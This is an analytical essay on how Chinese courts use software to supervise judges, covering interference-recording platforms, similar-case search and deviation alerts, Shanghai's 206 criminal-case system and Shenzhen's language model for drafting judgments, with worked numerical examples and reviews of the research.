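The platforms do enforce deadlines, and these made more difference in a dispute over 700,000 yuan's worth of cement. The head of the local political-legal committee summoned the judge and the court's president to report on the case, and made it clear that he favored the company that had refused to pay. The president suggested delaying the decision in the hope that the official would leave his post. The deadline for closing the case came before he left, and the judge ruled against the company. A neighboring court with a related case gave in to the same official.

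About a year later, the Supervisory Commission, the state's anti-corruption body, investigated the official over something else and discovered his interference in both cases. The neighboring court was reprimanded. The judge who had resisted wasn't criticized, even though he had failed to record the interference. Here the authorities learned about off-the-record pressure by investigating a person, which court software can't do.

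Court leaders also go off the record for official reasons. In one intermediate court, the share of cases that a higher court revised or sent back rose from under 10% to 20% after judges gained more power. A vice president began requiring a briefing on every case in which a panel member dissented. She signed nothing, but the judges had so far followed all her suggestions. Xin He notes that this got around the Supreme People's Court's restrictions on leaders' involvement. *The Mechanisms and Motives of Court Leaders' Supervision* (Fan 2025) describes a broader pattern in which methods of supervising judges change often and supplement one another, with some growing as others decline. If so, a platform that blocks one method may lead court leaders to use another more.

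The duty to record interference therefore seems to have stopped the crudest pressure and pushed some of the rest into private conversation. In *Fewer illegitimate influences, more Communist Party control*, an essay based on the same research, Xin He predicts that control over judges will become more intense or individualized as technology advances. That may be right, but the changes he found can be explained without software. Wang's *Overcoming Embeddedness* (2020) draws on 67 interviews with judges and lawyers in Zhejiang, Chongqing and Yunnan in 2018. Like Papagianneas, Wang credits Xi Jinping's consolidation of power for the greater autonomy of judges there. None of these places is in Sichuan or Jiangxi, so neither platform can have produced the change.

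If courts with such platforms now reported more interventions by their leaders, the leaders might be intervening more often, or they might be recording what they used to do by phone. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask the judges privately and compare their answers with the database.

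## Similar-case search and alerts for unusual judgments

The Yibin and Jiangxi platforms mostly track how a case moves through a court, while two other tools deal with the result. Similar-case search means looking up judgments in similar earlier cases before deciding the present one. A deviation alert automatically warns that a draft judgment differs from the usual result in similar cases. Both tools are meant to steer judges, and both responded to the end of sign-off. Meng Yu and Guodong Du write in The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* that some of the courts that gave up sign-off early found their judges were applying different standards. The Supreme People's Court wanted another way to supervise judges, and chose "similar judgments for similar cases".

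### The 2020 search rule

The Supreme People's Court issued its guidance on similar-case search in July 2020. According to a summary by the US Library of Congress, *China* (2020), a judge must search when:

- someone proposes sending the case to the professional judges' meeting or the adjudication committee
- the legal rule is unclear, or courts have not settled on one
- the court's president or a division chief orders a search
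- other circumstances call for one.

A routine case under settled law therefore needs no search. Some local authorities went further. Wang Yan and Sun Muran (2020), in a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, point out that in 2019 Beijing's high court had already required a search in every ordinary civil case. Beijing's prosecutors adopted their own search rule in 2023.

An earlier case counts as similar if its judgment is final and it resembles the new one in its basic facts, disputed points or legal questions. The judge works down four levels and may stop at the first one that produces a match:

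1. guiding cases issued by the Supreme People's Court
2. that court's model cases and its own judgments
3. reference cases and judgments of the province's high court
4. judgments of the next court up and of the judge's own court.

Judges "should refer to" a guiding case, the first level, unless it conflicts with later law. Cases at the lower levels are only for consideration, and those from the past three years take priority. In *The Pattern of Regional Differences in Judicial Justice*, Jiang Guohua and Sun Qiwei (2024) read the rule as an admission that judgments differ by region, because the third and fourth levels include only cases from the court's own province.

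The lower levels matter a lot in practice because there are so few guiding cases. Only 173 existed at the end of 2021, according to *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts* (Yuan, 2022). Yuan, a law student who had interned in three courts, rarely found one that fitted.

The judge in charge decides whether a case is similar and is responsible for the accuracy of the search. The case file must include a report on the search, but the parties cannot see the report. If a party cites a guiding case, the court must state in its judgment whether it followed the case and why. It can respond to other cited cases more informally. *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), on the Supreme People's Court Monitor blog, suggests that judges would do so orally, because written reasons expose them to more risk under the responsibility system.

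### What it costs to depart

A judge who departs from an ordinary earlier judgment breaks no rule. But a possible conflict with a judgment of the same or a higher court puts the case among the Four Types, which court leaders supervise. In December 2021, the Supreme People's Court adopted measures with a stricter procedure. According to CMS's *PRC Supreme People's Court Enacts New Document to Unify Standards* (2021), these measures concern how that court itself applies the law. If a panel's proposed result conflicts with a guiding case or an earlier judgment of the Supreme People's Court, or would set a new standard, the panel must propose discussing it at a professional judges' meeting. Yuan writes that such bodies are generally very cautious about supporting a departure. Departing from an earlier case therefore takes time and attracts the attention of superiors.

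Since 2024 judges have also had to search the People's Court Case Database, a collection of edited cases that the Supreme People's Court has approved. *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures*, a blog post, translates the main articles of the database's May 2024 rules. Courts must decide "with reference to" similar cases in the database and must respond in the judgment if a party cites one. Courts may use these cases in their reasoning but not as the legal basis of the decision. How judges use the database also counts in evaluations of their work.

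The People's Court Case Database is the most centralized part of the system. Lower courts, universities and members of the public can propose cases, but a division of the Supreme People's Court, one of the court's leaders and its research office all review them. After about ten months, the database held 4,338 cases (Finder, *Update on the People's Court Case Database*), a tiny fraction of those Chinese courts decide each year.

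### How the software raises an alert

Matching and alert systems differ, but they generally involve four steps:

1. The software extracts the features of the case from the file. For a theft, these might be the amount taken, any previous convictions, and whether the thief confessed. Chinese judgments are convenient for this because each part opens with the same fixed words.
2. It scores earlier cases by how closely they resemble the new one and ranks them. Simple methods compare words. More advanced ones use a neural network to turn each text into numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers even when their wording differs.
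3. It calculates a usual result and a range around it from the closest matches.
4. It compares the draft with that range and sends a warning if the draft falls outside.

A matching tool can stop after the second step and leave the judge to read the cases. *Foreign Experience and a Chinese Plan for Sentencing Information Systems* (Cai Xilei, 2023) describes systems in Canada, Australia, Israel and elsewhere that show judges how past sentences were distributed. The Chinese alerts that Meng and Du describe also go to the judge's superiors, who are supposed to start supervising the case. Courts used the alerts mainly for criminal sentences, which are easy to compare because they are numbers, while a ruling on whether someone breached a contract has no obvious average.

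Software can also predict a sentence instead of averaging past ones. *Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making* describes a neural network that does this, built from 460,486 published judgments. The researchers flagged judgments that differed too much from the prediction, then asked legal experts to examine two of them. This was a research exercise, and two cases are too few to estimate how often such alerts are wrong.

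### One more aggravating fact

In an invented example, similar thefts drew an average sentence of 10 months with a standard deviation of 2 months. The standard deviation measures how widely the sentences are spread. A court has set its software to warn of any draft more than two standard deviations from the average, so the usual range runs from 6 to 14 months. A judge drafts a sentence of 16 months:

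(16 − 10) / 2 = 3

The draft is three standard deviations out, and the software alerts the division chief. The judge then records one more aggravating fact, that the thief entered a home. The software now compares the draft with thefts from homes, which drew an average of 14 months with the same spread:

(16 − 14) / 2 = 1

The alert disappears, although the sentence is still 16 months. If the thief really entered a home and the judge had forgotten to record it, the alert has usefully prompted a correction, but if the thief only reached a shared hallway, the judge has made an unusual sentence look normal. The software treats both cases the same because it uses only the recorded facts.

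A judge can also hide leniency this way. A 9-month sentence for theft from a home is 2.5 standard deviations below the average of 14 months. If the judge leaves out that the theft was from a home, the sentence is only half a standard deviation below the average of 10 months, and nobody gets a warning.

Whoever enters the facts therefore keeps much of the discretion that the alert is supposed to limit. This is usually the judge or an assistant, though police and prosecutors write much of a criminal file before the judge sees it. The judge's freedom is limited because a previous conviction appears in other records and a defendant can appeal against an invented fact. The judge has more freedom with descriptions that call for judgment, such as whether a confession was sincere or an injury serious.

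The people who configure the system also have power. If past sentences had a standard deviation of 4 months instead of 2, the original 16-month draft would be only 1.5 standard deviations from the average and would not trigger an alert. A court with inconsistent past sentencing would therefore get fewer warnings than a consistent one, unless someone tightened the limit.

Matching cases on more facts helps only up to a point, because each added fact makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer cases to compare. With 100 matches and a standard deviation of 2 months, the average has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of 2/√100, or 0.2 months. With four matches, the standard error is 1 month, and one unusual judgment can change the average a lot.

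### "Multiple-choice justice"

*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), by the legal scholar Jiajun Luo, provides the best evidence that these tools constrain judges. Based on fieldwork and documents, it reports that judges must justify deviations from similar cases to court leaders before they can proceed. Some platforms also propose "corrections" automatically. Internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as a similar case. One provincial high court described the change as going from people watching people to an algorithm watching people.

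That description leaves out the leaders who receive the justifications. The algorithm flags drafts that need explaining, but a leader with influence over the judge's career decides whether the explanation is good enough. A judge who can't easily predict the leader's reaction has a reason to stay within the usual range of results, even when the law would support a different one. Luo sees this as a presumption against independent reasoning. The effect could be large even if leaders rarely rejected an explanation, since judges might drop unusual results before drafting them.

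Judges in one Jiangsu court told Luo that their platform offered "multiple-choice justice", with little room to add their own views before the judgment was final. They were describing software that drafts whole judgments from templates, so the remark is better evidence about drafting tools than about alerts. Luo also found judges who started from a recommended outcome and then looked for precedents to support it. A search report written this way would look the same as one from a judge who had read the cases first.

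Luo's short essay establishes that the procedure exists in some courts and that some judges feel confined by it. It gives no figures for how many judges had to justify a deviation or how many changed a draft as a result, so it doesn't show how much case outcomes have changed.

### Poor matches and thin reports

Earlier research found that some judges hardly used such systems. Judges in one city told Zuo Weimin (2019, *Hot and Cold*) that their matching system's suggestions were imprecise. The cases came from a few provinces, such as Henan and Shandong, and clustered in certain years. Many judges used commercial online search tools instead. In Jiangsu, some primary court judges said they had never used the province's system.

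This need not contradict Luo, who was writing about seven years later and may have seen different software. Judges can ignore a list of suggestions more easily than an alert that stops them from proceeding. But some complaints have persisted. Meng and Du also heard that matches were too imprecise and that experienced judges didn't need them, though new judges were willing to learn from them. The judges most wanted software that would write judgments for them. During Yuan's internships, which ended in 2022, the system's suggestions were often too few or not accurate enough, and Yuan could get them only on certain computers connected to the court's internal network.

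By 2024 the technology still had serious problems. Xie, Yin and Qiao concluded in *A Survey on Law Case Retrieval Technology* (2024) that most search platforms were at an early stage and lacked stable, explainable algorithms. In *From Experiential Rationality to Digital Rationality* (2024), three judges at Shanghai's Hongkou district court listed problems with data, information processing, algorithms and citation. They proposed adding deviation alerts to matching platforms, which suggests that many didn't have them yet. These assessments predate some newer language models, which should be much better at recognizing that two differently worded cases raise the same issue.

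Software that read judgments better would still have incomplete data. Zuo points out that courts publish some kinds of cases, such as official corruption and lawsuits against the government, much less completely than others. Published judgments also omit much of what decided the case, including the discussions of the panel and the adjudication committee. If a court ruled for a company because its workers were about to protest, the published text might mention only the contract. Software trained on that text would learn that such contracts favor the company.

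The searches are often superficial. Yuan writes that the judge's assistant usually does the search, after a first pass by a law student if the assistant has one. The report typically copies the reasoning of earlier cases without explaining how it applies to the new one. But in 2018, before the search was compulsory, Yuan saw an assistant at a branch of the Supreme People's Court find an earlier judgment that went against her proposed ruling and rebut it point by point. A supervisor who only checks that a report is in the file can't tell that assistant's work from a student's copying.

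In *The Judge under Constant Observation*, Fan Chuanming argues that digital supervision exposes judges to their superiors at every stage and easily leads to uniformity in form only. This fits Yuan's account better than Luo's stronger claim that algorithms now reshape how judges reason. There is little empirical research on either side, however. Of the 55 Chinese articles on smart courts that Papagianneas (2021) collected for *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?*, only six included a case study, a survey or court visits.

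### Evasion that researchers have found

Many judges follow guiding cases without saying so. Sun Haibo (2018), in *The Implicit Application of Guiding Cases and Its Correction*, cites a count of 549 uses of guiding cases, of which 351 were unacknowledged. For example, Sun describes judges who ignored a party's request to apply a guiding case on road accidents but ruled as it required. That case established that a victim's existing frailty does not reduce what the driver owes.

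A survey in Sichuan that Sun cites found that 93.7% of judges habitually looked for similar cases, but fewer than 20% favored citing them in judgments. A judge who cites a case must argue that it is similar, and can be blamed for a mistake in that argument. A judge who follows a case without citing it gets a safe result without having to make the argument.

This evades the duty to explain, but the central rule still determines the result, so counting citations would underestimate the Supreme People's Court's influence. Sun adds that silent use can help a judge resist pressure from a leader. Leaders can also exploit the system. Sun quotes research describing cases in which the leader's opinion came first and someone then found precedents to support it.

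Lu Xingfu's *On Departing from Guiding Cases and Its Limits* (2022) found that other judges also avoided guiding cases they should have followed. They invoked the public interest, interpreted the guiding case improperly, or relied on the idea that China is not a case-law country. *On the Determination of Similarity Between Case Facts* (2024) found that judges had little motivation to use the new case database.

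The documented forms of gaming concern citations, search reports and the interpretation of guiding cases. None of these studies documents a judge changing the recorded facts to silence an alert, as in the theft example. Judges could also reword a draft until the alert goes away, or choose a different legal category for the dispute. All three methods are plausible because they are easy to use and hard to prove, but so far they are only possibilities.

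A researcher with access to court data could check whether judges adjust the recorded facts to avoid alerts. If alerts changed sentences, fewer drafts would propose 16 months, while the recorded facts would stay about the same. If judges were adjusting the facts, sentences would stay about the same, but more of the severe ones would be in cases recorded as involving a home. To make this check possible, the platforms would have to keep earlier versions of each draft, and courts would have to let outsiders see them.

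### Whose standard judges follow

Even if nobody evades them, sentencing alerts may have limited room to change results. Wu Yuhao's *The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion* (2021) examined nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offenses. Differences between judges explained 5–11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the average, and only a few departed from it markedly. Wu suggests concentrating on those few, especially those who stand out for several kinds of crime.

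Checking a judge's whole record seems more sensible than questioning every unusual draft, since one odd case is weaker evidence about the judge. But Wu takes the facts of each case from the judgments. If judges describe a case in whatever way fits the sentence they want, some of their influence will look like a difference between cases, and the 5–11% estimate will be too low.

In many systems, the average they stay close to is also local. Jiang and Sun Qiwei found that judges in richer areas treat the theft or loss of a given sum as less harmful than judges in poorer areas do. An alert based on each province's own judgments would preserve this difference, while one based on a national average would flag judges in richer areas for leniency and those in poorer areas for severity. Someone has to choose which average to use, and Beijing might prefer either.

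The law professor Donald Clarke, commenting on Yuan's account in *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts—Comments and Response*, thinks the use of cases looks less like respect for precedent than like a bureaucracy trying to reduce errors. The preference for recent cases fits that reading, since a judge who follows the latest judgments of the courts above her is unlikely to be reversed, whether or not those judgments are right. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, warned in March 2026 that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness.

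On this evidence, the alerts mainly hold judges to past averages and make them answer to the leaders of their own court, who receive the warnings and assess the judges' explanations. Internal authorities also often decide which cases are similar. The Supreme People's Court has the most influence when it has issued a guiding case on the exact legal question or approved a case for the database. In what Finder calls an unscientific sample, experienced judges told her they would consult the database because they had to and because it helped when it contained a similar case. Several said it had too few cases in any one area to allow a comparison, and one found the facts too abstract.

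The database generally allows no more than two cases on the same legal issue. Two cases can show judges which reading of a statute the Supreme People's Court prefers, but they are too few to calculate the usual sentence for a theft. The software still has to work that out from other judges' past decisions.

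## Shanghai's 206 system for criminal cases

Similar-case search and deviation alerts are used once a case has reached a judge. Shanghai's 206 system for criminal cases starts earlier, by checking the evidence police collect. It later suggests whether to detain the suspect and what sentence would be usual.

The central Party leadership ordered the creation of the 206 system. On February 6, 2017, Meng Jianzhu, head of the Party's Central Political-Legal Commission, visited Shanghai's high court and gave it the job. The system apparently takes its name from that date. *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* (Cui, 2017), by the court's president at the time, describes how his staff worked with the city's police and prosecutors and with iFlytek, a Chinese technology company. Within two years, more than 400 officials and 300 iFlytek employees had worked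 on the project, according to *China uses AI assistive tech on court trial for first time* (Jiang, 2019).

The software was meant to support a 2014 reform intended to make the trial, rather than the police file, decide whether a defendant was guilty. Cui wanted to stop errors that begin with the police and pass through the prosecutors' office to the court. He also argued that AI can reduce favoritism because it has no material desires or personal ties. This is close to the argument about rulers and officials described earlier, though Cui meant it as praise. Meng was more cautious. Caixin Global's *Could AI Transform China's Legal System?* (2017) reports that he told a conference such systems would not replace the independent judgment of the people handling cases.

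### Checking evidence from arrest to trial

The evidence check compares a case file with a list of what the file should contain. The software extracts facts from the scanned documents and looks for missing items, procedural mistakes and contradictions between pieces of evidence. If it finds a problem, it warns the official handling the case with what China Daily's *Technology in the interest of justice* (2017) calls a "red light". In a stabbing case, for example, it might flag a file that includes a knife but no record of where the police found it.

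For the first seven offenses, including homicide, theft and telephone fraud, Cui's team wrote lists totaling 1,039 standards, or about 150 per offense. The standards differ by stage of the case, since evidence that justifies an arrest may not justify a conviction. By January 2019 the system had guides for 102 common types of case and model questions for police interrogations.

Cui reports that in the trial run, between May and October 2017, 25 police units, prosecutors' offices and courts entered 65 cases with 20,192 pieces of evidence. The software found 48 flaws, or about one for every 420 pieces of evidence. Cui doesn't mention how serious the flaws were or how many others the software missed, so the low number could mean that the police had been careful or that the software wasn't very good at finding mistakes.

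In January 2019 a Shanghai court used the system during a trial for the first time, in a robbery and murder case. A screen faced everyone in the room, including the public gallery, and showed evidence when the judge, the prosecutor or the defense asked for it.

### Suggesting detention and sentences

To decide whether to hold a suspect before trial, Chinese officials must consider whether there is evidence of a crime, whether the crime is likely to lead to a prison sentence, and whether the suspect is dangerous, for instance because he might flee or threaten a witness. Guo and Yang (2025) point out in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System* that officials interpret danger differently. Shanghai's high court therefore developed a scoring system with 32 indicators. An official enters the information, the software calculates a risk level, and the official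 decides whether to hold the suspect.

Guo and Yang add that no data clearly show such scores to be more accurate than officials' own assessments. This would be hard to establish, because if a suspect with a high score stays in detention, nobody finds out whether he would have fled.

To calculate a usual sentence, the system matches the case with earlier ones, much as the previous section describes. It considers more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven him. Its developers fed it about 36,000 theft trials from Shanghai's courts between 2012 and 2016, but could find only 591 homicides from five years. A person close to the project told Caixin Global that a machine needed at least tens of thousands of cases to learn from. Newer language models can probably learn from fewer, but 591 homicides are still a thin basis for calculating a sentence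 once they are sorted by motive, weapon and criminal record, and mistakes matter most for this offense.

### Faster cases and more accepted recommendations

The best figures on the system's effects come from two legal scholars, Wanqiang Wu and Xifen Lin, who obtained data from Shanghai's procuratorate (the prosecutors' office) and did fieldwork. *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025) examines three settings in which prosecutors and judges used the system, and their blog post *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) summarizes the results. Cases handled with AI took 23% less time than those handled without it. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI and 65.6% of those made without it.

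Judges rejected about 34% of the ordinary recommendations and 24% of the AI-assisted ones, a difference of 10.2 percentage points. Rejections were therefore about 30% less common with AI assistance, which would be a large effect for office software if the software caused it.

The post doesn't explain why some cases were handled with AI and others without, which matters a lot. In this invented example, the AI has no effect. With or without the system, simple cases take 10 days and hard ones take 20, and judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in hard ones. The only difference is that prosecutors use the system more often in simple cases.

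| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of simple cases | 86% | 52% |
| Average time | 0.86 × 10 + 0.14 × 20 = 11.4 days | 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 20 = 14.8 days |
| Recommendations accepted | 0.86 × 80% + 0.14 × 50% = 75.8% | 0.52 × 80% + 0.48 × 50% = 65.6% |

The AI cases take 23% less time, and the acceptance rates exactly match those that Wu and Lin found. The real figures may not have come about this way, but the percentages alone can't rule it out. It is also fairly plausible that prosecutors would use the system more for simple cases, since it had far more thefts than homicides to learn from. If they mainly consulted it when they were unsure, the bias could run the other way, and the true effect would be larger than the reported figures.

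Even if the system did raise the acceptance rate, there are at least three possible reasons:

- **Better advice.** Prosecutors may have learned from the system what judges usually impose. "Better" here means closer to past sentences, which isn't the same as fairer.
- **Deference.** Judges may have been less willing to reject a number that they knew came from the system.
- **Shared data.** Judges may have looked up the case in the same system and seen the same number. Their agreement with the prosecutor would then be no independent check on the recommendation, and an error in the data would mislead both of them.

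These explanations differ on who decides the sentence. If prosecutors' recommendations have improved, judges still decide, and prosecutors have become good at predicting what they will do. If judges are deferring to the recommendations, prosecutors have gained influence over them. If judges and prosecutors are both relying on the same software, some of the influence belongs to whoever chose its cases and variables. Researchers could start to separate these explanations by asking judges to write down a sentence before they see the recommendation, then checking how often and by how much they change it.

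### The first number on the screen

Wu and Lin's fieldwork made them worry about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. When the system showed prosecutors a sentence before they had formed their own view, they found it very hard to depart from it, even if the facts called for a different one.

Anchoring affects experienced lawyers even when the number is obviously meaningless. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a well-known 2006 study by Englich and colleagues in which legal professionals adjusted their sentences toward random numbers. In one experiment, they had produced the numbers themselves by throwing dice. A prediction based on thousands of real cases should be harder to ignore than a pair of dice, and it is also more useful. A prosecutor who follows the system toward the usual sentence for a routine theft may well be treating the thief more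 fairly, but following it does harm when the case is unusual.

Research on American courts gives some reason to doubt that the pull is very strong. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026) reviews studies of software that makes predictions such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a court date. Judges often overrode the software, and its effects on their decisions were modest at most. In the first randomized field trial, judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but they made about as many mistakes as judges who hadn't seen them. Another study found that the advice had less influence over time.

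It isn't clear how much of this carries over to Shanghai. An American judge who sees a risk score must still decide what it means for the sentence, whereas the 206 system displays a proposed sentence. Chinese officials also have more reason to worry about what a superior will think of an unusual result. But Wu and Lin's evidence for anchoring comes from fieldwork, and their summary gives no estimate of how many months it adds to or takes off a sentence. The effect in Shanghai could be anywhere from trivial to serious, and nobody has published an experiment that would narrow the range.

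Wu and Lin suggest having judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. This could reduce anchoring, but it would do less to stop officials from blaming the system for mistakes, another problem they found. If a sentence is wrong, the fault might lie with the algorithm, the company that made it, the prosecutor who used it or the judge who went along. An official who followed the recommendation can blame the others, while one who departed from it has to defend the decision alone, and under the judicial responsibility reform a judge may have to do so years later. Officials therefore have a reason to follow a recommendation even when they think it is wrong.

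This gives the central government more uniform sentences, but the threat of lifelong responsibility only works if it is clear who is responsible.

### Defense lawyers without access

Defense lawyers can't use the system or challenge its algorithms, and Wu and Lin write that they often don't know it played a part in their client's case. The public screen at the 2019 trial displayed evidence, which is different from showing the defense how the software predicts a sentence for the prosecutor. The companies that supply the software treat its workings as trade secrets.

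This is unfair to defendants and leaves mistakes in place. If the system has recorded that a victim hasn't forgiven the accused when she has, the defense lawyer is most likely to know and to have a reason to complain. Judges and prosecutors have less time and less motive to check. So the central government, which says it wants fewer wrongful convictions, loses one of its easier ways to learn where the software goes wrong. Guo and Yang propose giving defendants the right to know when officials use such tools, to access them and to have the result explained.

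### Predictions in plea bargaining

Access matters most in plea leniency cases, in which a suspect admits guilt and accepts a punishment in return for a lighter sentence. These now make up 87% of criminal cases in China, according to Wu and Lin. The Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's top prosecutors' office, reported in March 2026 that prosecutors charged 1.404 million people in 2025, so plea leniency probably affects more than a million people a year nationwide.

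Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor can use the system in these negotiations. She shows the suspect a prediction of three to five years in prison and offers to recommend the lower end if he pleads guilty now. The suspect can't check whether the range is right, and his lawyer, if he has one, can't rerun the case with different facts. The prosecutor can also choose when to show the prediction. If she thinks a case deserves three years and the system predicts two, she can decide not to mention it. Wu and Lin don't report how often prosecutors do any of this.

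Once the suspect agrees, the recommendation goes to a judge, who is already generally required to accept it under the Criminal Procedure Law. Anything that makes judges accept more recommendations therefore shifts discretion from the court to the prosecutor, who works for a different agency in the same city, rather than to Beijing. Judges still use some discretion, and they rejected about a quarter of the AI-assisted recommendations in Wu and Lin's data.

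The evidence checks help the courts, which have often been weaker than the police. Shanghai's high court led the work on the evidence standards, and police who follow them have to collect what a judge will later want to see. So the same system may have strengthened judges at the start of a case and prosecutors at the end.

Beijing chose the project, and Cui writes that the evidence standards followed the Central Political-Legal Commission's requirements as well as local practice. Beijing's influence over sentences looks much weaker. For theft, at least, the software was trained on cases tried in Shanghai, so it suggests the sentence that is usual there. Other provinces began trying out the 206 system in May 2018, but Guo and Yang found that regions had built different systems, most were still at the pilot stage, and there was no common standard for evaluating them.

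### How far officials rely on it

The system had helped with more than 31,000 criminal cases by April 2019, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai improves legal practice with intelligent system* (2019). Wu and Lin write that Shanghai expects to use it in all criminal cases. But case totals don't show how often prosecutors relied on the predicted sentence. Wu and Lin list the system's use, accuracy and transparency among its critical challenges.

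There is little public evidence on whether officials work around the 206 system. The easiest way would be to satisfy its evidence checklist without improving the evidence. For example, police who know that the software checks for a signed record of where they found a knife can produce one even if it is false. The system also stores audio and video recordings, which would make some kinds of fabrication riskier if someone reviews them.

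The agencies also seem to have kept more of their own arrangements than the early reports implied. Cui wrote in 2017 that the shared platform had removed the long-standing "information barriers" between police, prosecutors and courts. A more recent procurement document for Shanghai's courts describes a new system meant to break down barriers between the same agencies. Case files would pass through a hub belonging to the political-legal committee, a Party body, which would then be well placed to see what all three agencies are doing.

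Shanghai's police are upgrading their own case-handling system, and its prosecutors have a separate language model. Plans for that model's 2026 upgrade place it within a national program that the Supreme People's Procuratorate launched in 2025, with one set of tools at the national level and others in selected provinces. If the prosecutors' model comes to recommend sentences, discretion that has moved from Shanghai's judges to its prosecutors could then move to Beijing through the prosecutors' hierarchy, with little involvement from the Supreme People's Court.

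## Shenzhen's language model for drafting judgments

On June 28, 2024, Shenzhen's courts launched a system that uses a large language model to help judges write the reasons for their decisions. It leaves the result to the judge, unlike Shanghai's 206 system, which proposes a criminal sentence that officials can accept or reject. Much of what outsiders know about the Shenzhen system comes from John Zhuang Liu, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the project from early on. In an interview for Yicai's *AI Has Taken Part in Over 600,000 Shenzhen Cases* (2026), he said no other country had tried such a system.

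### Building the system

Shenzhen's intermediate court started the project in 2023 because its judges had too many cases and ChatGPT had just shown what language models could do. The Supreme People's Court had also endorsed judicial AI in a December 2022 opinion, which set goals for 2025 that included less routine work for judges, cleaner justice and better court management. The Shenzhen court worked with a Chinese AI company, funded the project and seconded 11 judges to it full time. Liu compares them to product managers at a technology firm, because they made sure the software did what judges needed.

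More judges joined later. In total, 40 helped develop the system and at least 300 others tested it, according to *From Assisted Case Handling to Digitally Native* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily article on a white paper that the Shenzhen courts published in September 2026.

The developers began with a general Chinese language model, which Liu describes only as a leading one at the time, and trained it further on legal material. This included:

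- all national laws, administrative regulations and judicial interpretations in force
- judgments from the public website China Judgments Online and from the People's Court Case Database
- legal books and articles
- answers from an online service that handles legal questions.

At launch, the model had been trained on about two trillion Chinese characters and was roughly the size of GPT-3.5, which ran the first version of ChatGPT. That is small and old by 2026 standards. The court has since replaced or expanded the underlying models and, by its own count, made three major changes to the system's architecture.

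The system searches a legal database and gives the model the text it finds, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation, rather than relying on the model's memory of the statutes. Judges can trace a passage back to its source. Liu says the risk of invented law is now very low, and many judges who use the system have told him the same. One reason he gives is that Chinese judges can't base the reasoning in a judgment on earlier cases, so the system mostly has to find statutes. That is less true now that courts must respond when a party cites a case from the People's Court Case Database. Retrieval also guarantees only that an article exists and has been quoted correctly, and lawyers still disagree about whether the right article fits the dispute.

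### From the case file to the draft

Liu describes three main functions:

1. **Reading the file.** The system summarizes the facts from the complaint, the defense and the evidence, and identifies the points in dispute.
2. **Preparing the hearing.** It suggests questions for the judge to ask. The court thinks this mainly helps less experienced judges.
3. **Drafting the reasons.** Once the judge has reached a preliminary decision, it writes the part of the judgment that justifies it. Liu considers this the core of the system.

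The system first covered civil and commercial cases, and the court later added administrative and criminal ones. A fact sheet by the secretariat of Hong Kong's legislature, *Shenzhen's Use of AI to Assist Government* (2025), lists two more modules. One checks whether new lawsuits meet the filing requirements. The other monitors every stage of a trial, and the system can warn of potential problems as they arise. According to the fact sheet, the developers also built certain established adjudication rules into the hearing module. Whoever picked those rules has some influence over what judges ask about.

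In 2026 the courts added agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. A judge can ask a question, and the agent works out how to answer it from the case file. Southern Metropolis Daily describes two types. One is for particular kinds of dispute. It extracts the key facts, does legal calculations and analyzes the case in depth. The other handles procedure. It reminds the judge of the next step and, once she confirms, drafts routine documents and archives finished cases.

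The courts say they have ruled out any function that produces a conclusion with one click. The system runs on a closed network and logs both its own analysis and the judges' decisions. So judges may experience it as a writing assistant, but it is also a monitoring system, much like Jiangxi's "e-assistant".

### Decide, draft, revise

Liu and Xueyao Li interviewed about twenty judges and developers between July and November 2024, the model's first five months of operation. According to *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li 2025), the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment.

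In an invented example, a woman transfers 200,000 yuan to a friend who is opening a restaurant. The restaurant fails. She says the money was a loan, and he says it was an investment. They signed nothing. In his messages he promised to "return the money by spring", but she often asked him about the restaurant's profits. The model summarizes the dispute and identifies the main question as whether the payment was a loan or an investment. The judge hears both sides, decides it was a loan and enters that result. The model then writes several paragraphs about the promise to return the money and the law on private lending, and the judge corrects and signs the draft.

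Liu and Li contend that this pattern is typical and will survive better AI, because judges will remain responsible for their judgments. That is a good reason to expect judges to keep signing them, but a weaker reason to expect judges to always decide first, since a judge can take responsibility for a result that someone or something else suggested.

Twenty interviews are enough to discover how a new tool fits into people's work, and the study is unusual in having any access. But some of the interviewees had built the system, and the others were describing their own conduct while the court was promoting the system as a national first. Official policy requires judges to decide first, so they had good reason to say they did. Interviews also can't show how often judges decide first or how much they change in the last step. The study ended in November 2024, so it doesn't cover the 2026 agents,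 although Liu has stayed in touch with the people he interviewed.

Liu is also deputy director of a Ministry of Justice laboratory, and the Supreme People's Court consulted Li in November 2026 on its draft rules for AI in trials. These ties might make them less willing to criticize the project, so their worry about its effect on judges deserves some weight.

### Good reasons for either result

Shenzhen's drafting function could widen a judge's discretion, whereas most of the software described so far narrows it. Deviation alerts discourage unusual results, and the 206 system shows prosecutors a number.

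If the judge in the restaurant case had decided that the money was an investment, the model could have written equally fluent paragraphs about the questions on profits and the lack of any agreed interest or loan contract. Both judgments would cite real law and real evidence. The judge might have chosen between them after reading the messages carefully, or because the friend's uncle works for the city government.

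Writing the reasons herself would have been some check on the judge's decision. A judge who struggles to explain a result may begin to suspect that it is wrong. Even if she doesn't, a thin or evasive explanation can alert the losing party, the division chief and the appeal court that something is odd about the case. If the language model writes equally good reasons for sound and unsound decisions, these readers can learn much less from a judgment. In the compliance model described earlier, the probability of detection then falls, even though the court is logging more than ever.

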